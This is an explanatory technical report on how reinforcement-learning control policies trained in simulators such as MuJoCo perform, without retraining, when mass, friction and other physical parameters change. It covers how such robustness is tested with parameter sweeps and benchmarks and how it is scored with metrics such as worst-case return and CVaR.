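# Zero-shot transfer of reinforcement-learning policies to changed mass, friction and other physical parameters, and how robustness is measured

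## Policies, simulators and physical parameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward later. Robotics is one of its main uses. Because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, engineers usually train the controller in a physics simulator and then move it to the robot. The simulator needs values for the mass of every limb, the friction of the floor and the damping of each joint, and these are never exactly right. The true values also change as the robot wears out, picks up loads or walks from carpet onto tile. This report covers how a trained controller performs when such values change and it is not retrained.

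### Decision processes and return

Reinforcement-learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states, which for a robot are typically the positions and velocities of its joints. A is the set of actions, such as motor torques. R assigns a reward to each step, T gives the probability of each next state, and p is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

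A policy, written π, is a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. In this literature it is usually a neural network, trained by changing its weights.

One run from a starting state to the end is an episode. The return is the cumulative reward of one episode:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 37%, and at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of rewards. That sum may not converge over an endless episode, so researchers either cap the number of steps or discount rewards. In this section, return means the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode of at most 1,000 steps.

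### One body, many sets of parameters

The physical parameters, written ξ, are the constants that determine the simulator's dynamics. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) describe a simulator as a family of decision processes M_ξ, one for each value of ξ. These processes share the same states, actions and reward, and differ only in their dynamics P_ξ, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For one simulated runner, ξ consists of seven masses and a friction coefficient.

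J(π, ξ) is the average return of policy π over many episodes in M_ξ. Robustness concerns how J varies with ξ while π stays the same.

Kirk and colleagues use a broader version of this idea, the contextual Markov decision process, in which a "context" may also alter the reward, the starting states or the sensor readings. The context changes only between episodes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses this formalism but keeps the reward fixed, lets the context change properties such as gravity or friction, and draws training and test contexts from two separate distributions. Its policy does not receive the context as an input, which is also normal on a robot.

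The nominal parameters are the simulator's default values, and an ordinary policy trains only on these. The uncertainty set is the range of values over which a policy should work, usually given as one interval per parameter. For the eight-parameter runner, Tiboni and colleagues let the torso mass vary from 0.32 to 12.4 and the friction coefficient from 0.02 to 0.78. Both intervals run from about 5% to 195% of the nominal value. They made the ranges as wide as they could while avoiding masses so close to zero that the simulation becomes unstable. This choice is reasonable, but other ranges are possible, so calling a policy "robust" means little without stating the uncertainty set.

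Zero-shot transfer means using a policy under new parameters without updating its weights. Kirk and colleagues rule out both further training in the test environments and using data from them beforehand. A policy may still carry memory between steps within an episode, because this doesn't change its weights. Kirk and colleagues give practical reasons for studying this strict case. Current algorithms often need too much data, and behave too unsafely while learning, to train on hardware from scratch. In high-stakes uses, engineers may also have to verify or audit a policy, and they would have to repeat that work after every update. A robot that keeps learning after deployment also has to perform tolerably well from the start.

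A seed is one independent training run, started from its own random numbers. Tiboni and colleagues ran 10 seeds per method in their simulated comparisons. One of the rival methods varied considerably more between seeds than theirs did, so a single run is weak evidence about a method.

### The gap between simulator and reality

In practice, the most important change of parameters is the move from simulator to real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the two environments, meaning how far the simulator's next states and sensor readings depart from those of the real system. The performance gap is defined for a particular policy, as the absolute difference between its expected return in simulation and on the robot.

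A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap if its behaviour does not depend much on what the simulator models inaccurately. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore consider a perfect simulator unnecessary as well as unattainable. However, the performance gap alone does not show whether a policy works, because a policy that fails equally badly in simulation and in the real world has a gap of zero.

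Wrong values for mass, inertia and friction account for only part of the reality gap. Most simulators also treat limbs as perfectly rigid and simplify the contact between surfaces. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. Changing the physical parameters ξ leaves these simplifications in place, so a policy that performs well under changed parameters in simulation can still fail on a real robot.

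### MuJoCo and the standard test bodies

Much of the evidence on changed parameters comes from the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, the company Roboti developed it. Google DeepMind acquired it and made it free to use in October 2021, then opened the source code in May 2022.

MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter sets out the equations of motion. In slightly simplified notation they are

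M·a = τ + F − c

where a is the vector of joint accelerations and M is the inertia matrix. The term τ collects the motor torques and passive forces such as joint damping, F is the effect of contact forces on the joints, and c contains gravity together with the Coriolis and centrifugal terms. At each time step the engine works out the contact forces, solves for a, and moves the body forward by a few thousandths of a second.

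The physical parameters enter this equation in different places. Mass appears in M and, through weight, in c. Damping is part of τ. Friction limits the sideways part of a contact force and has no term of its own. The policy controls only the motor torques. The same torques produce different accelerations on a heavier body, so within a few steps the body is in a different state.

Researchers seldom build new bodies for these experiments. Most take them from Gymnasium, a library of test environments that the Farama Foundation maintains.

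- The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* is a one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, which hops forward in a vertical plane by means of three motors.
- The foundation's *Walker2D* adds a second leg to the same design and has six motors.
- The foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the eight-parameter runner mentioned above, is a flat figure with a front leg and a back leg, also with six motors.
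- The foundation's *Ant* is a four-legged body in three dimensions with eight motors; despite its name it stands 75 cm tall and weighs about 911 g.
- The foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* is a pole hinged to a cart, which the policy pushes left or right to keep the pole upright.

None of these is a good model of a real robot. The Farama Foundation, in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, dates the models to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic, but notes that hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers have used them. They are useful for comparing results across papers, though their nominal parameters can change between versions. In versions 2 to 4 of the walker, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. Two papers that report results "at nominal friction" can therefore have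 tested different walkers. Tiboni and colleagues centred their friction ranges for the two feet on 1.9 and 0.9, which matches the older versions.

### Why a fixed controller fails when mass changes

A block on a frictionless rail is enough to show the problem. Suppose a controller pulls the block towards position x = 0 with the force −k·x − d·x′, where x′ is the block's velocity. This is a policy with two weights: k sets the pull per metre of displacement, and d sets the braking force per unit of speed. For a block of mass m, Newton's second law gives

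m·x″ = −k·x − d·x′

The behaviour depends on the damping ratio, ζ = d / (2√(k·m)). At ζ = 1, a block that starts from rest returns to zero as fast as possible without crossing it. Below 1, the block overshoots zero and swings back. The first overshoot, as a fraction of the starting displacement, is exp(−π·ζ / √(1 − ζ²)).

Let k = 100 N/m and d = 20 N·s/m, which gives critical damping for a 1 kg block. With k and d unchanged, heavier blocks behave as follows.

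| Mass | Damping ratio | Overshoot | Time of furthest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1 | none | – |
| 4 kg | 0.5 | 16% | 0.73 s |
| 9 kg | 1/3 | 33% | 1.0 s |

The controller still applies the braking that suits a 1 kg block, but a heavier block has more momentum, so it doesn't stop in time. Aljalbout and colleagues list overshooting and undershooting as the symptom of wrong simulator parameters.

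Better weights exist for each mass: d = 40 removes the overshoot at 4 kg, and d = 60 removes it at 9 kg. An engineer who does not know the mass could simply use d = 60 throughout. No block up to 9 kg would then overshoot, but the 1 kg block would creep home, with a time constant of about 0.58 seconds instead of 0.1. A fixed rule that looks only at position and velocity has to pay for safety at 9 kg with speed at 1 kg. (A policy with memory could avoid some of that cost, because the block's response to a known force reveals its mass.)

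### Why a gait fails when friction drops

Friction behaves more like a threshold. MuJoCo's standard contact model limits the sideways force at a foot to μ times the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient. On level ground the normal force averages the body's weight, m·g, so the forward push is at most μ·m·g. Dividing by m gives

forward acceleration ≤ μ·g

The maximum forward acceleration that friction allows is μg, regardless of the robot's mass. With g = 9.81 m/s², a gait that needs 4 m/s² of forward acceleration requires μ of at least 4/9.81, or about 0.41. At μ = 0.8 the limit is 7.8 m/s², well above what the gait needs. The foot still holds at μ = 0.5, where the limit is 4.9 m/s², but slips at μ = 0.4, where it is 3.9 m/s².

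The exact figure applies to a steady push. A running body presses harder on the ground at some moments than at others, so whether it slips depends on the ratio of horizontal to downward force at each instant. The calculation still gives a rough idea of how widely conditions can vary within an uncertainty set. Across the friction range that Tiboni and colleagues chose for the half cheetah, the traction limit falls from 7.7 to 0.2 m/s².

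### Why return drops abruptly

A 16% overshoot often reduces return by far more than 16%, because the policy earns no further reward after a fall ends the episode. The rules for ending an episode differ between simulated bodies.

| Body | Reward per step | The episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1 | the pole tilts beyond 0.2 radians (11°) |
| Hopper | 1 + forward speed − a small cost for large torques | the torso drops below 0.7 m or tilts beyond 0.2 radians |
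| Walker | as for the hopper | the torso leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0 m or tilts beyond 1 radian (57°) |
| Ant | 1 + forward speed − costs for torques and contact forces | the torso leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Half cheetah | forward speed − a cost for large torques | never |

A hopper that moves at 2 m/s collects about 3 points per step, or 3,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. If a heavier torso makes it fall after 100 steps, it collects about 300, even though it hopped well until then.

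A 4% increase in the mass of the block on the rail can cut the return by more than 90%. In this example, the block earns 1 point per step, with the hopper's time step of 0.008 seconds, and the episode ends if the block overshoots by more than 20% of its starting displacement. At 4.7 kg, the overshoot is 19.5% and the return is the full 1,000. At 4.9 kg, the overshoot is 20.4%, so the episode ends within 0.8 seconds and the return is below 100.

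Half cheetah episodes always run to the end. When the half cheetah slips, it slows down, and its return falls roughly in line with its speed. A halved return may therefore mean slow running on the half cheetah, while on the hopper it may mean that half the episodes ended in an early fall.

### Three kinds of failure

A low return under changed parameters can have three causes: wrong tuning, unfamiliar states, or an impossible task.

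The policy is wrongly tuned for the 4 kg block. The states are ordinary, but the policy responds to them in a way that suits a different mass. Training on heavier blocks would find better weights. This is the main idea behind domain randomization, which draws new parameters for each training episode.

Changed parameters create a separate problem when they lead to states the policy did not encounter in training. Released from rest on the right, the 1 kg block never crosses to the left, but the 9 kg block does, by a third of its starting displacement. The linear rule happens to give a sensible pull there too, because the same formula applies everywhere. A neural network trained only with the 1 kg block would have no experience of the left-hand side, and its output there could be almost anything. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*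 (2024) makes the general point that changed dynamics expose an agent to different parts of the state space.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even a slightly unfamiliar state can sharply reduce an agent's performance. They rebuilt *Amidar*, a video game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies, so that they could edit its state directly. They then started a trained agent with one segment already filled, a position that could never occur in training but is slightly closer to winning than the normal start. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. The rules of the game had not changed, so wrong tuning cannot explain the drop. The agent played from screen images, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about walking robots. In locomotion, wrong tuning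 and unfamiliar states also tend to occur together, as with the 9 kg block, where poor braking leads to unfamiliar states.

The clearest example of an impossible task comes from Tiboni and colleagues. They placed a cart on a frictionless slope of angle ω, with a motor that can push with a force of at most a_max. Gravity pulls the cart down the slope with the force F_g·sin ω, where F_g is its weight, so the cart can hold its position only if

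|ω| ≤ arcsin(a_max / F_g)

If the motor can push with half the cart's weight, it can counter gravity only on slopes of up to 30°. The uncertainty set extends to 90° in each direction, so it includes slopes on which every possible policy fails. Training can correct failures caused by wrong tuning or unfamiliar states, but only a stronger motor or a smaller uncertainty set can eliminate these.

Whether a parameter setting is labelled impossible depends on what the task requires. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3 rules out a gait that needs 4 m/s² of horizontal acceleration, but a gentler gait may still cross it. If success requires a return that only fast running can reach, the same floor may make success impossible.

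No simple formula shows whether a hopper with twice the mass and half the friction can still do its task, but a practical check is to train a new policy on only those parameters. Witty and colleagues similarly trained benchmark agents on each of their test conditions. If the new policy succeeds, the task is possible, and better training could in principle have prevented the original policy's failure. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the training run itself may have gone wrong.

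## How a trained policy is tested on changed mass and friction

The usual test is a parameter sweep. Researchers train a policy, stop updating its weights, and run it in simulators whose physical parameters differ from those used in training. They then plot the average undiscounted return against the varied parameter. A robust policy's return stays high far from the parameter's nominal value.

### The steps of a sweep

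In a typical recent test, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) varies mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time on the two-legged walker, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value in steps of 0.1. At each setting, the researchers run policies from five seeds and plot the mean return with a 95% confidence interval.

Setting a parameter means overwriting a number in the simulator's model of the body before an episode starts, and the choice of number affects how the body moves. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, varied the torso's density instead of its mass. If the torso keeps its shape, doubling its density doubles both its mass and its rotational inertia (resistance to rotation). Doubling the mass alone leaves the rotational inertia unchanged, so the torso moves differently than it would with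 doubled density, even though its mass is the same.

The height of the curve at parameter value ξ is an average over S seeds and N episodes per seed:

Ĵ(ξ) = (1 / (S·N)) · Σₛ Σₙ G(s, n, ξ)

where G(s, n, ξ) is the return of episode n with the policy from seed s. Abdullah and colleagues averaged over 20 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 20 episodes per policy, with five seeds.

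Running more test episodes cannot make up for training with too few random seeds. Suppose the average returns of policies trained from different seeds have a standard deviation of 500, and the returns of any one policy vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 300. With five seeds and 20 episodes per seed, the standard error of the mean return is √(500²/5 + 300²/100), or about 226. Ten times as many episodes per seed would reduce it only to 224, while spreading the original 100 episodes over 20 seeds would reduce it to 116.

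Error bands also differ between papers. Some show one standard deviation, while *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shades one standard error over five runs. For five runs, one standard error is 0.45 standard deviations, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations to each side. A standard-error band can therefore make the same data look more certain, because the 95% confidence band is almost three times as wide.

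### Several parameters at once

A one-parameter sweep misses combinations such as a heavy torso on a slippery floor. A grid over several parameters includes them, but the number of points multiplies with each parameter added. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues divided the ranges of three parameters into ten segments each, which gave 1,000 points, and ran five episodes at every point. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, testing one policy this way can take five million simulated steps, as many as training it took.

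With 11 parameters, the same grid would have 100 billion points. Abdullah and colleagues instead tested 1,000 simulated hoppers that differed in all 11 parameters (limb densities, joint properties and floor friction) and plotted the distribution of returns. Most returns were around 1,000 with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and around 3,000 with their own robust method.

A sweep can also include changes so large that it no longer separates good methods from bad ones. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, making the cart much heavier pushed most methods towards failure on the inverted pendulum. *GEM* (2026) reports a more extreme case on AntMaze, where the ant earns reward only for reaching a goal in a maze. Every method scored close to zero with rescaled body masses, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the algorithms.

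### The mass and friction tests of 2017

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) provided an early template for these sweeps in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They tested whether training against an adversary, a second learner that pushes the body off balance, also prepares a policy for changed physics. Their baseline was TRPO, a standard algorithm without an adversary. They trained 50 policies per task from different seeds, all at nominal parameters. The nominal torso mass was 6.36 for the half cheetah and 3.53 for both the hopper and the walker. For the inverted pendulum, they varied the mass of the pole, nominally 4.89.

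The first sweep changed only the mass. The second changed only the friction coefficient and left out the pendulum, which has no contact with the ground. A third test varied torso mass and friction together on the hopper and the half cheetah, and a heat map showed the return at each combination. Pinto and colleagues also left out a swimming robot, because changes in mass or friction hardly affected its policy.

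The TRPO policies lost much of their return when friction differed from training. The adversarially trained policies lost less, and they also earned higher returns at most combinations of mass and friction in the heat maps. Pinto and colleagues published the sweep results only as plots, so measuring the exact size of the advantage requires running both methods again.

Researchers still use this test. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies the same changes of torso mass and friction to the hopper, with the stated aim of avoiding parameters that favour its own method. This precaution is sensible because researchers who choose the parameters after seeing the results can usually find some that make a new algorithm look good.

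### A common benchmark: fixed, random and extreme parameters

By 2018, papers on generalization used different tasks, parameters and test procedures. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a common benchmark with six tasks. Four are small classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and holding a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). The other two are the half cheetah and the hopper.

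Each task has three versions. In the fixed version (D, for "deterministic"), every parameter has its default value. In the random version (R), each episode draws every parameter uniformly from an interval around the default. In the extreme version (E), each parameter comes from one of two intervals just outside the random one.

| Task | Parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
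| Pendulum | length, mass | 1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5 |
| Half cheetah | motor power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| Hopper | motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Half cheetah and hopper | torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Half cheetah and hopper | friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The remaining tasks follow the same scheme. In the random version of CartPole, for example, the push force ranges from 5 to 15 (default 10), the pole length from 0.25 to 0.75 (default 0.5), and the pole mass from 0.05 to 0.5 (default 0.1). MountainCar varies the push force and the car's mass, and Acrobot varies the length, mass and moment of inertia of its links.

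Packer and colleagues chose the parameter ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would perform poorly in the random version and fail in the extreme one. In the extreme version, all parameters are extreme at once, so the benchmark never tests a hopper with a normal torso on an unusually slippery floor.

Three training versions and three test versions make nine pairings. In the notation of Packer and colleagues, DR means training on D and testing on R. They condensed the nine success rates into three scores:

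- Default = DD
- Interpolation = RR
- Extrapolation = (DR · DE · RE)^(1/3)

The last score is a geometric mean, which a single bad result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Success rates of 80%, 40% and 10% have an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 32%, and if any rate is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

Each task has its own success criterion. The half cheetah and the hopper must walk 20 metres. In CartPole, the policy must balance the pole for 195 of 200 steps. In MountainCar, it must climb the hill within 110 steps, and in Acrobot, it must complete the swing-up within 80 steps. In Pendulum, it must keep the pendulum within 60° of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps.

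### Why the plain algorithms came out ahead

Packer and colleagues compared two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two schemes meant to improve generalization. EPOpt updates the policy only on its worst episodes, and RL² gives the policy a memory so it can adapt to its environment. Both schemes need a base algorithm, so the researchers combined each with A2C and with PPO. They trained every algorithm for 15,000 episodes, tested the plain and EPOpt policies over 1,000 episodes, and repeated the entire procedure five times. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, in percent.

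| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalized better than the specialized schemes. Plain A2C did almost as well when trained on random parameters as on the fixed task. EPOpt failed with A2C. It improved PPO, but raised interpolation performance substantially only on Pendulum and the hopper. RL² often failed to learn the default task, even though it had one practice episode in each test environment before the scored episode, which strict zero-shot transfer does not allow.

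Videos of the half cheetah suggest how training on random parameters helps. Under policies trained on the fixed version, the cheetah ran with its body fairly level, while under those trained on the random and extreme versions it leaned forward and could recover after falling on its face. In the more extreme settings it also took shorter, stiffer steps, which made it slower but harder to topple.

Two problems with the comparison weaken the broad conclusion. EPOpt with A2C solved 2% of default episodes, so its other scores reflect a failure to learn and are weak evidence of how a working EPOpt policy would transfer. The RL² rows also come from a network with memory, while the other rows come from a simpler network without it. With a memory network, plain PPO's score on Default fell to 27%, which may explain part of the poor result for RL² with PPO.

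The averages over six tasks also hide large differences. A2C and PPO both scored 78% on Default, but A2C succeeded in only 15% of hopper episodes, and PPO never succeeded on Pendulum. PPO's failure there accounts for most of EPOpt's apparent gain in extrapolation. Without Pendulum, PPO averages 58% on Extrapolation and EPOpt with PPO averages 60%, a lead of 2 points instead of 11. On Interpolation, EPOpt still leads by 9 points without Pendulum (87% against 78%), mainly because it raised the hopper's score from 40% to 81%.

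The definition of Extrapolation may also put the specialized schemes at a disadvantage. Two of its three factors come from policies trained on the fixed version, where the parameters never vary, so EPOpt has no difficult parameter settings to concentrate on and RL² has no differences between environments to learn about. Only the third factor, RE, measures how these schemes perform after training on varied parameters.

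Extreme parameters sometimes make a task easier. On MountainCar, plain PPO scored 84% on Interpolation and 90% on Extrapolation. Packer and colleagues traced the difference to settings with a strong push, which let the car climb the hill in far fewer than 110 steps.

The result is still a useful warning that a new method should beat a plain algorithm trained on random parameters, not just one trained at the nominal values. Abdullah and colleagues similarly complained in 2019 that papers on robust methods rarely compared them with other robust methods.

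### Whether training covered the test range

The same algorithm can score well or badly depending on its training conditions. On the half cheetah, plain PPO reached 95% on Interpolation and 39% on Extrapolation, so a paper that trained and tested only on the random version would report near-perfect transfer.

The boundary between settings inside and outside the training range is partly a matter of convention. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* counts settings from 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal as inside the range, although it describes its policies as trained under nominal dynamics. For the inverted pendulum, Abdullah and colleagues deliberately extended the test beyond the set of dynamics their method allowed for in training.

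Abdullah and colleagues trained one hopper policy while varying only torso density and friction, and another while varying all 11 parameters. They tested both on the 1,000 hoppers that differed in all 11. Most returns were near 3,000 for both policies, though the second reached higher returns. In this test, varying two well-chosen parameters during training gave much of the benefit of varying all of them.

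### Which policy gets tested

Training produces many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, whose returns fluctuate. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured returns differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 200 points. The highest-scoring one will on average score about 300 points above its true return. If researchers choose the checkpoint by its results on the test grid, they overstate the method's robustness by that amount.

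Zouitine and colleagues avoided this by testing every policy after exactly five million training steps. Packer and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate based on success in the training version of the environment, so their extrapolation scores come from policies not tuned on the harsher environments.

Picking the best seed for each method can reverse a comparison. In Pinto and colleagues' hopper tests at nominal parameters, the 50 adversarially trained policies had a higher average return than the 50 TRPO policies, but the best TRPO policy had a slightly higher return than the best adversarially trained one (3,614 against 3,590).

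### Fixed or drifting parameters

Most sweeps keep the parameters fixed throughout an episode. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that most methods that vary physical parameters in training do the same, and that this helps to avoid overly conservative policies. If an adversary could change a pendulum's mass and length at every step, the policy would have to prepare for motion that no real pendulum produces.

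Real parameters do drift, however, so Zouitine and colleagues allowed change but limited its speed. With ψₜ for the parameters at step t, each scaled so that its range runs from 0 to 1, they required

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L

At L = 0.001, a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps, a full episode, to cross its range. To find damaging drifts, the researchers trained an adversary against each finished policy for five million steps. A poorly trained adversary would make the policy look more robust than it is, so they also checked that the adversary's training had converged.

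They compared this test with the static grid of 1,000 points. The table shows some of their results for the ant. A score of 0 matches TD3, a standard algorithm trained at nominal parameters, and a score of 1 matches M2TD3, which trains against worst-case parameters.

| Training method | Static grid, average | Static grid, worst point | Damaging slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
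| Domain randomization | 1.65 | 0.06 | 1.58 |
| M2TD3 with slow drift in training | 1.60 | −0.06 | 1.52 |

Policies trained with domain randomization clearly outperform M2TD3 when parameters drift slowly, but do clearly worse than M2TD3 at the worst static point. Policies trained with slow drift show the same pattern. This is probably because a slow drift may take most of an episode to reach the worst combination of parameters, whereas the static test holds the ant at that combination from the first step. A policy that scores well under gradual change may therefore still do poorly under a constant, extreme load.

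Zouitine and colleagues also tested random drift at L = 0.1, a hundred times faster than in training. Policies trained with slow drift did better in this test than those trained with standard methods. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) tests sudden changes by having simulated cars drive onto patches of ice. The policies coped without further training, even though they observed only the car's current state.

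### Whether the reward changes with mass

A policy can earn less reward with a heavier body even if it moves just as well. Packer and colleagues point out that a slightly heavier torso changes the energy the half cheetah and the hopper use, and therefore their reward. Consider a hopper that moves at 2 m/s, loses 0.1 points per step for its torques, and earns 2,900 points in 1,000 steps. If a heavier torso raises that penalty to 0.3 points per step while the speed stays the same, the return drops to 2,700.

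The ant's penalty for contact forces adds to the problem, because a heavier ant presses harder on the ground. Such changes in reward were one reason Packer and colleagues counted successes, since the twenty metres required for success stay the same at any mass. But a success rate does not distinguish a policy that barely covers the distance from one that covers it easily, so reporting both reward and success rate is more informative.

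### Test suites of 2025 and 2026

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent suite. It has more than 60 tasks, including eleven with MuJoCo bodies such as the hopper, ant and half cheetah, and others with robot arms, hands and a humanoid. Researchers can disturb the policy's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. Changes to the environment include mass, torso length, gravity, wind and friction.

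A disturbance may be random noise, a change chosen by an adversary, or a lasting shift, such as lengthening a torso from 0.3 to 0.5. It may occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. Gu and colleagues found that current algorithms often fell short on difficult tasks even when the disturbance affected only one part of the process.

This flexibility makes it important to report the exact settings. A mass that changes between episodes and one that changes at every step are both "random disturbances" of the environment, but only the first resembles an ordinary sweep. Adding noise to the observations is a different test, because it leaves the body's dynamics unchanged. RRLS, a 2024 suite, focuses on changed environments.

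Newer test suites for robots that handle objects place more emphasis on changes during an episode. According to *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), robustness benchmarks normally set external conditions before the policy's first action. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) combines 22 changes made before an episode starts with 20 made during it. The 17 policies tested succeeded in 64% to 99% of ordinary episodes, but their average success rates were 34% to 71% with changes made before the start and 35% to 82% with changes made during the episode.

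Success when conditions changed before the start did not predict success when they changed during the task. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of episodes when the receptacle for an object had moved before the start, but in 29% when it moved during the task. When the camera changed instead, the policy succeeded in 6% of episodes if the change came before the start and 61% if it came during the task.

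*LIBERO-Pro2.0* leaves mass, inertia, friction, stiffness and damping unchanged by design, so a high score on it is not evidence that a robot can handle a heavier object or a more slippery surface.

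## How returns across the test grid become a robustness score

A sweep over K settings of the physical parameters gives K average undiscounted returns, Ĵ₁ to Ĵ_K. Researchers condense these into one or two scores to compare training methods, and the choice of score can change which method looks more robust.

Suppose researchers test two walking policies, A and B, at five friction coefficients, with 1.0 as the nominal value. The last row of this invented example shows the returns of specialists, which are policies each trained at only one of the five frictions.

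| Friction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 500 | 2,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Policy B | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,200 | 1,900 |
| Specialists | 1,600 | 2,800 | 3,600 | 3,400 | 3,000 |

### Seven scores for the same two policies

In the formulas below, ξ₀ stands for the nominal parameters and J*ₖ for the best return attainable at test point k.

| Score | Formula | A | B |
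|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | Ĵ(ξ₀) | 3,500 | 2,400 |
| Mean over the grid | (1/K) · Σ Ĵₖ | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| Worst-case return | min Ĵₖ | 500 | 1,500 |
| CVaR at α = 0.4 | mean of the αK lowest Ĵₖ | 1,250 | 1,700 |
| Success rate | share of cases with a return above 1,800 | 80% | 80% |
| Drop from nominal | (Ĵ(ξ₀) − min Ĵₖ) / Ĵ(ξ₀) | 86% | 38% |
| Largest regret | max (J*ₖ − Ĵₖ) | 1,100 | 1,200 |

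A wins on nominal return, mean and regret. B wins on worst-case return, CVaR and drop, and the two tie on success rate.

The nominal return does not measure robustness, but it shows how much performance a policy loses in ordinary conditions. The mean covers the whole grid, but a large gain at one point can offset a failure at another. For example, A's lead of 1,100 at friction 1.0 more than offsets its deficit of 1,000 at friction 0.2.

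Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, introduced M2TD3 and compared it with domain randomization on the inverted pendulum, with pole masses from 1 to 31. Out of a possible 1,000, the mean returns were close, at 966 for M2TD3 and 932 for domain randomization, but the worst-case returns were 822 for M2TD3 and 318 for domain randomization, whose policies did badly with light poles.

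The worst-case return depends on a single test point, so B's would still be 1,500 if it earned 1,500 at every friction. The score is also useless when the uncertainty set includes an impossible setting, such as a slope too steep for the cart's motor, because every policy then scores about equally badly.

Rare failures can also disappear from the worst-case return, because it uses the average return at each test point. Suppose a policy earns 3,000 in 90% of its episodes at every friction value, but falls early and earns 300 in the other 10%. The average at every test point is 2,730, so the worst-case return is also 2,730.

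Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of results. It equals the mean at α = 1 and the worst-case return at α = 1/K. The results can be test points, as in the table, or individual episodes. For the policy that falls in 10% of its episodes, the average over the worst 10% of test points is still 2,730, but the average over the worst 10% of episodes is 300. A CVaR figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states both α and what it averages over.

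The success rate is normally the share of episodes that succeed, but the table counts test points because the example has only average returns. The rate depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 1,400 instead of 1,800, B leads by 100% to 80%, and with 2,100, A leads by 60% to 40%. Near misses and complete failures also count the same. One method can even have a higher success rate but a lower reward than another, as in a cart-pole experiment discussed later.

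Plotting the success rate at every threshold avoids the need to choose one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended such curves, called performance profiles, for comparing algorithms across many tasks. These curves can also be used for a grid of physical parameters.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes sense when one unusual game would otherwise dominate an average over many games. But on a robustness grid, it discards the failures that the test is meant to find. A's interquartile mean would still be 2,500 if A earned nothing at friction 0.2.

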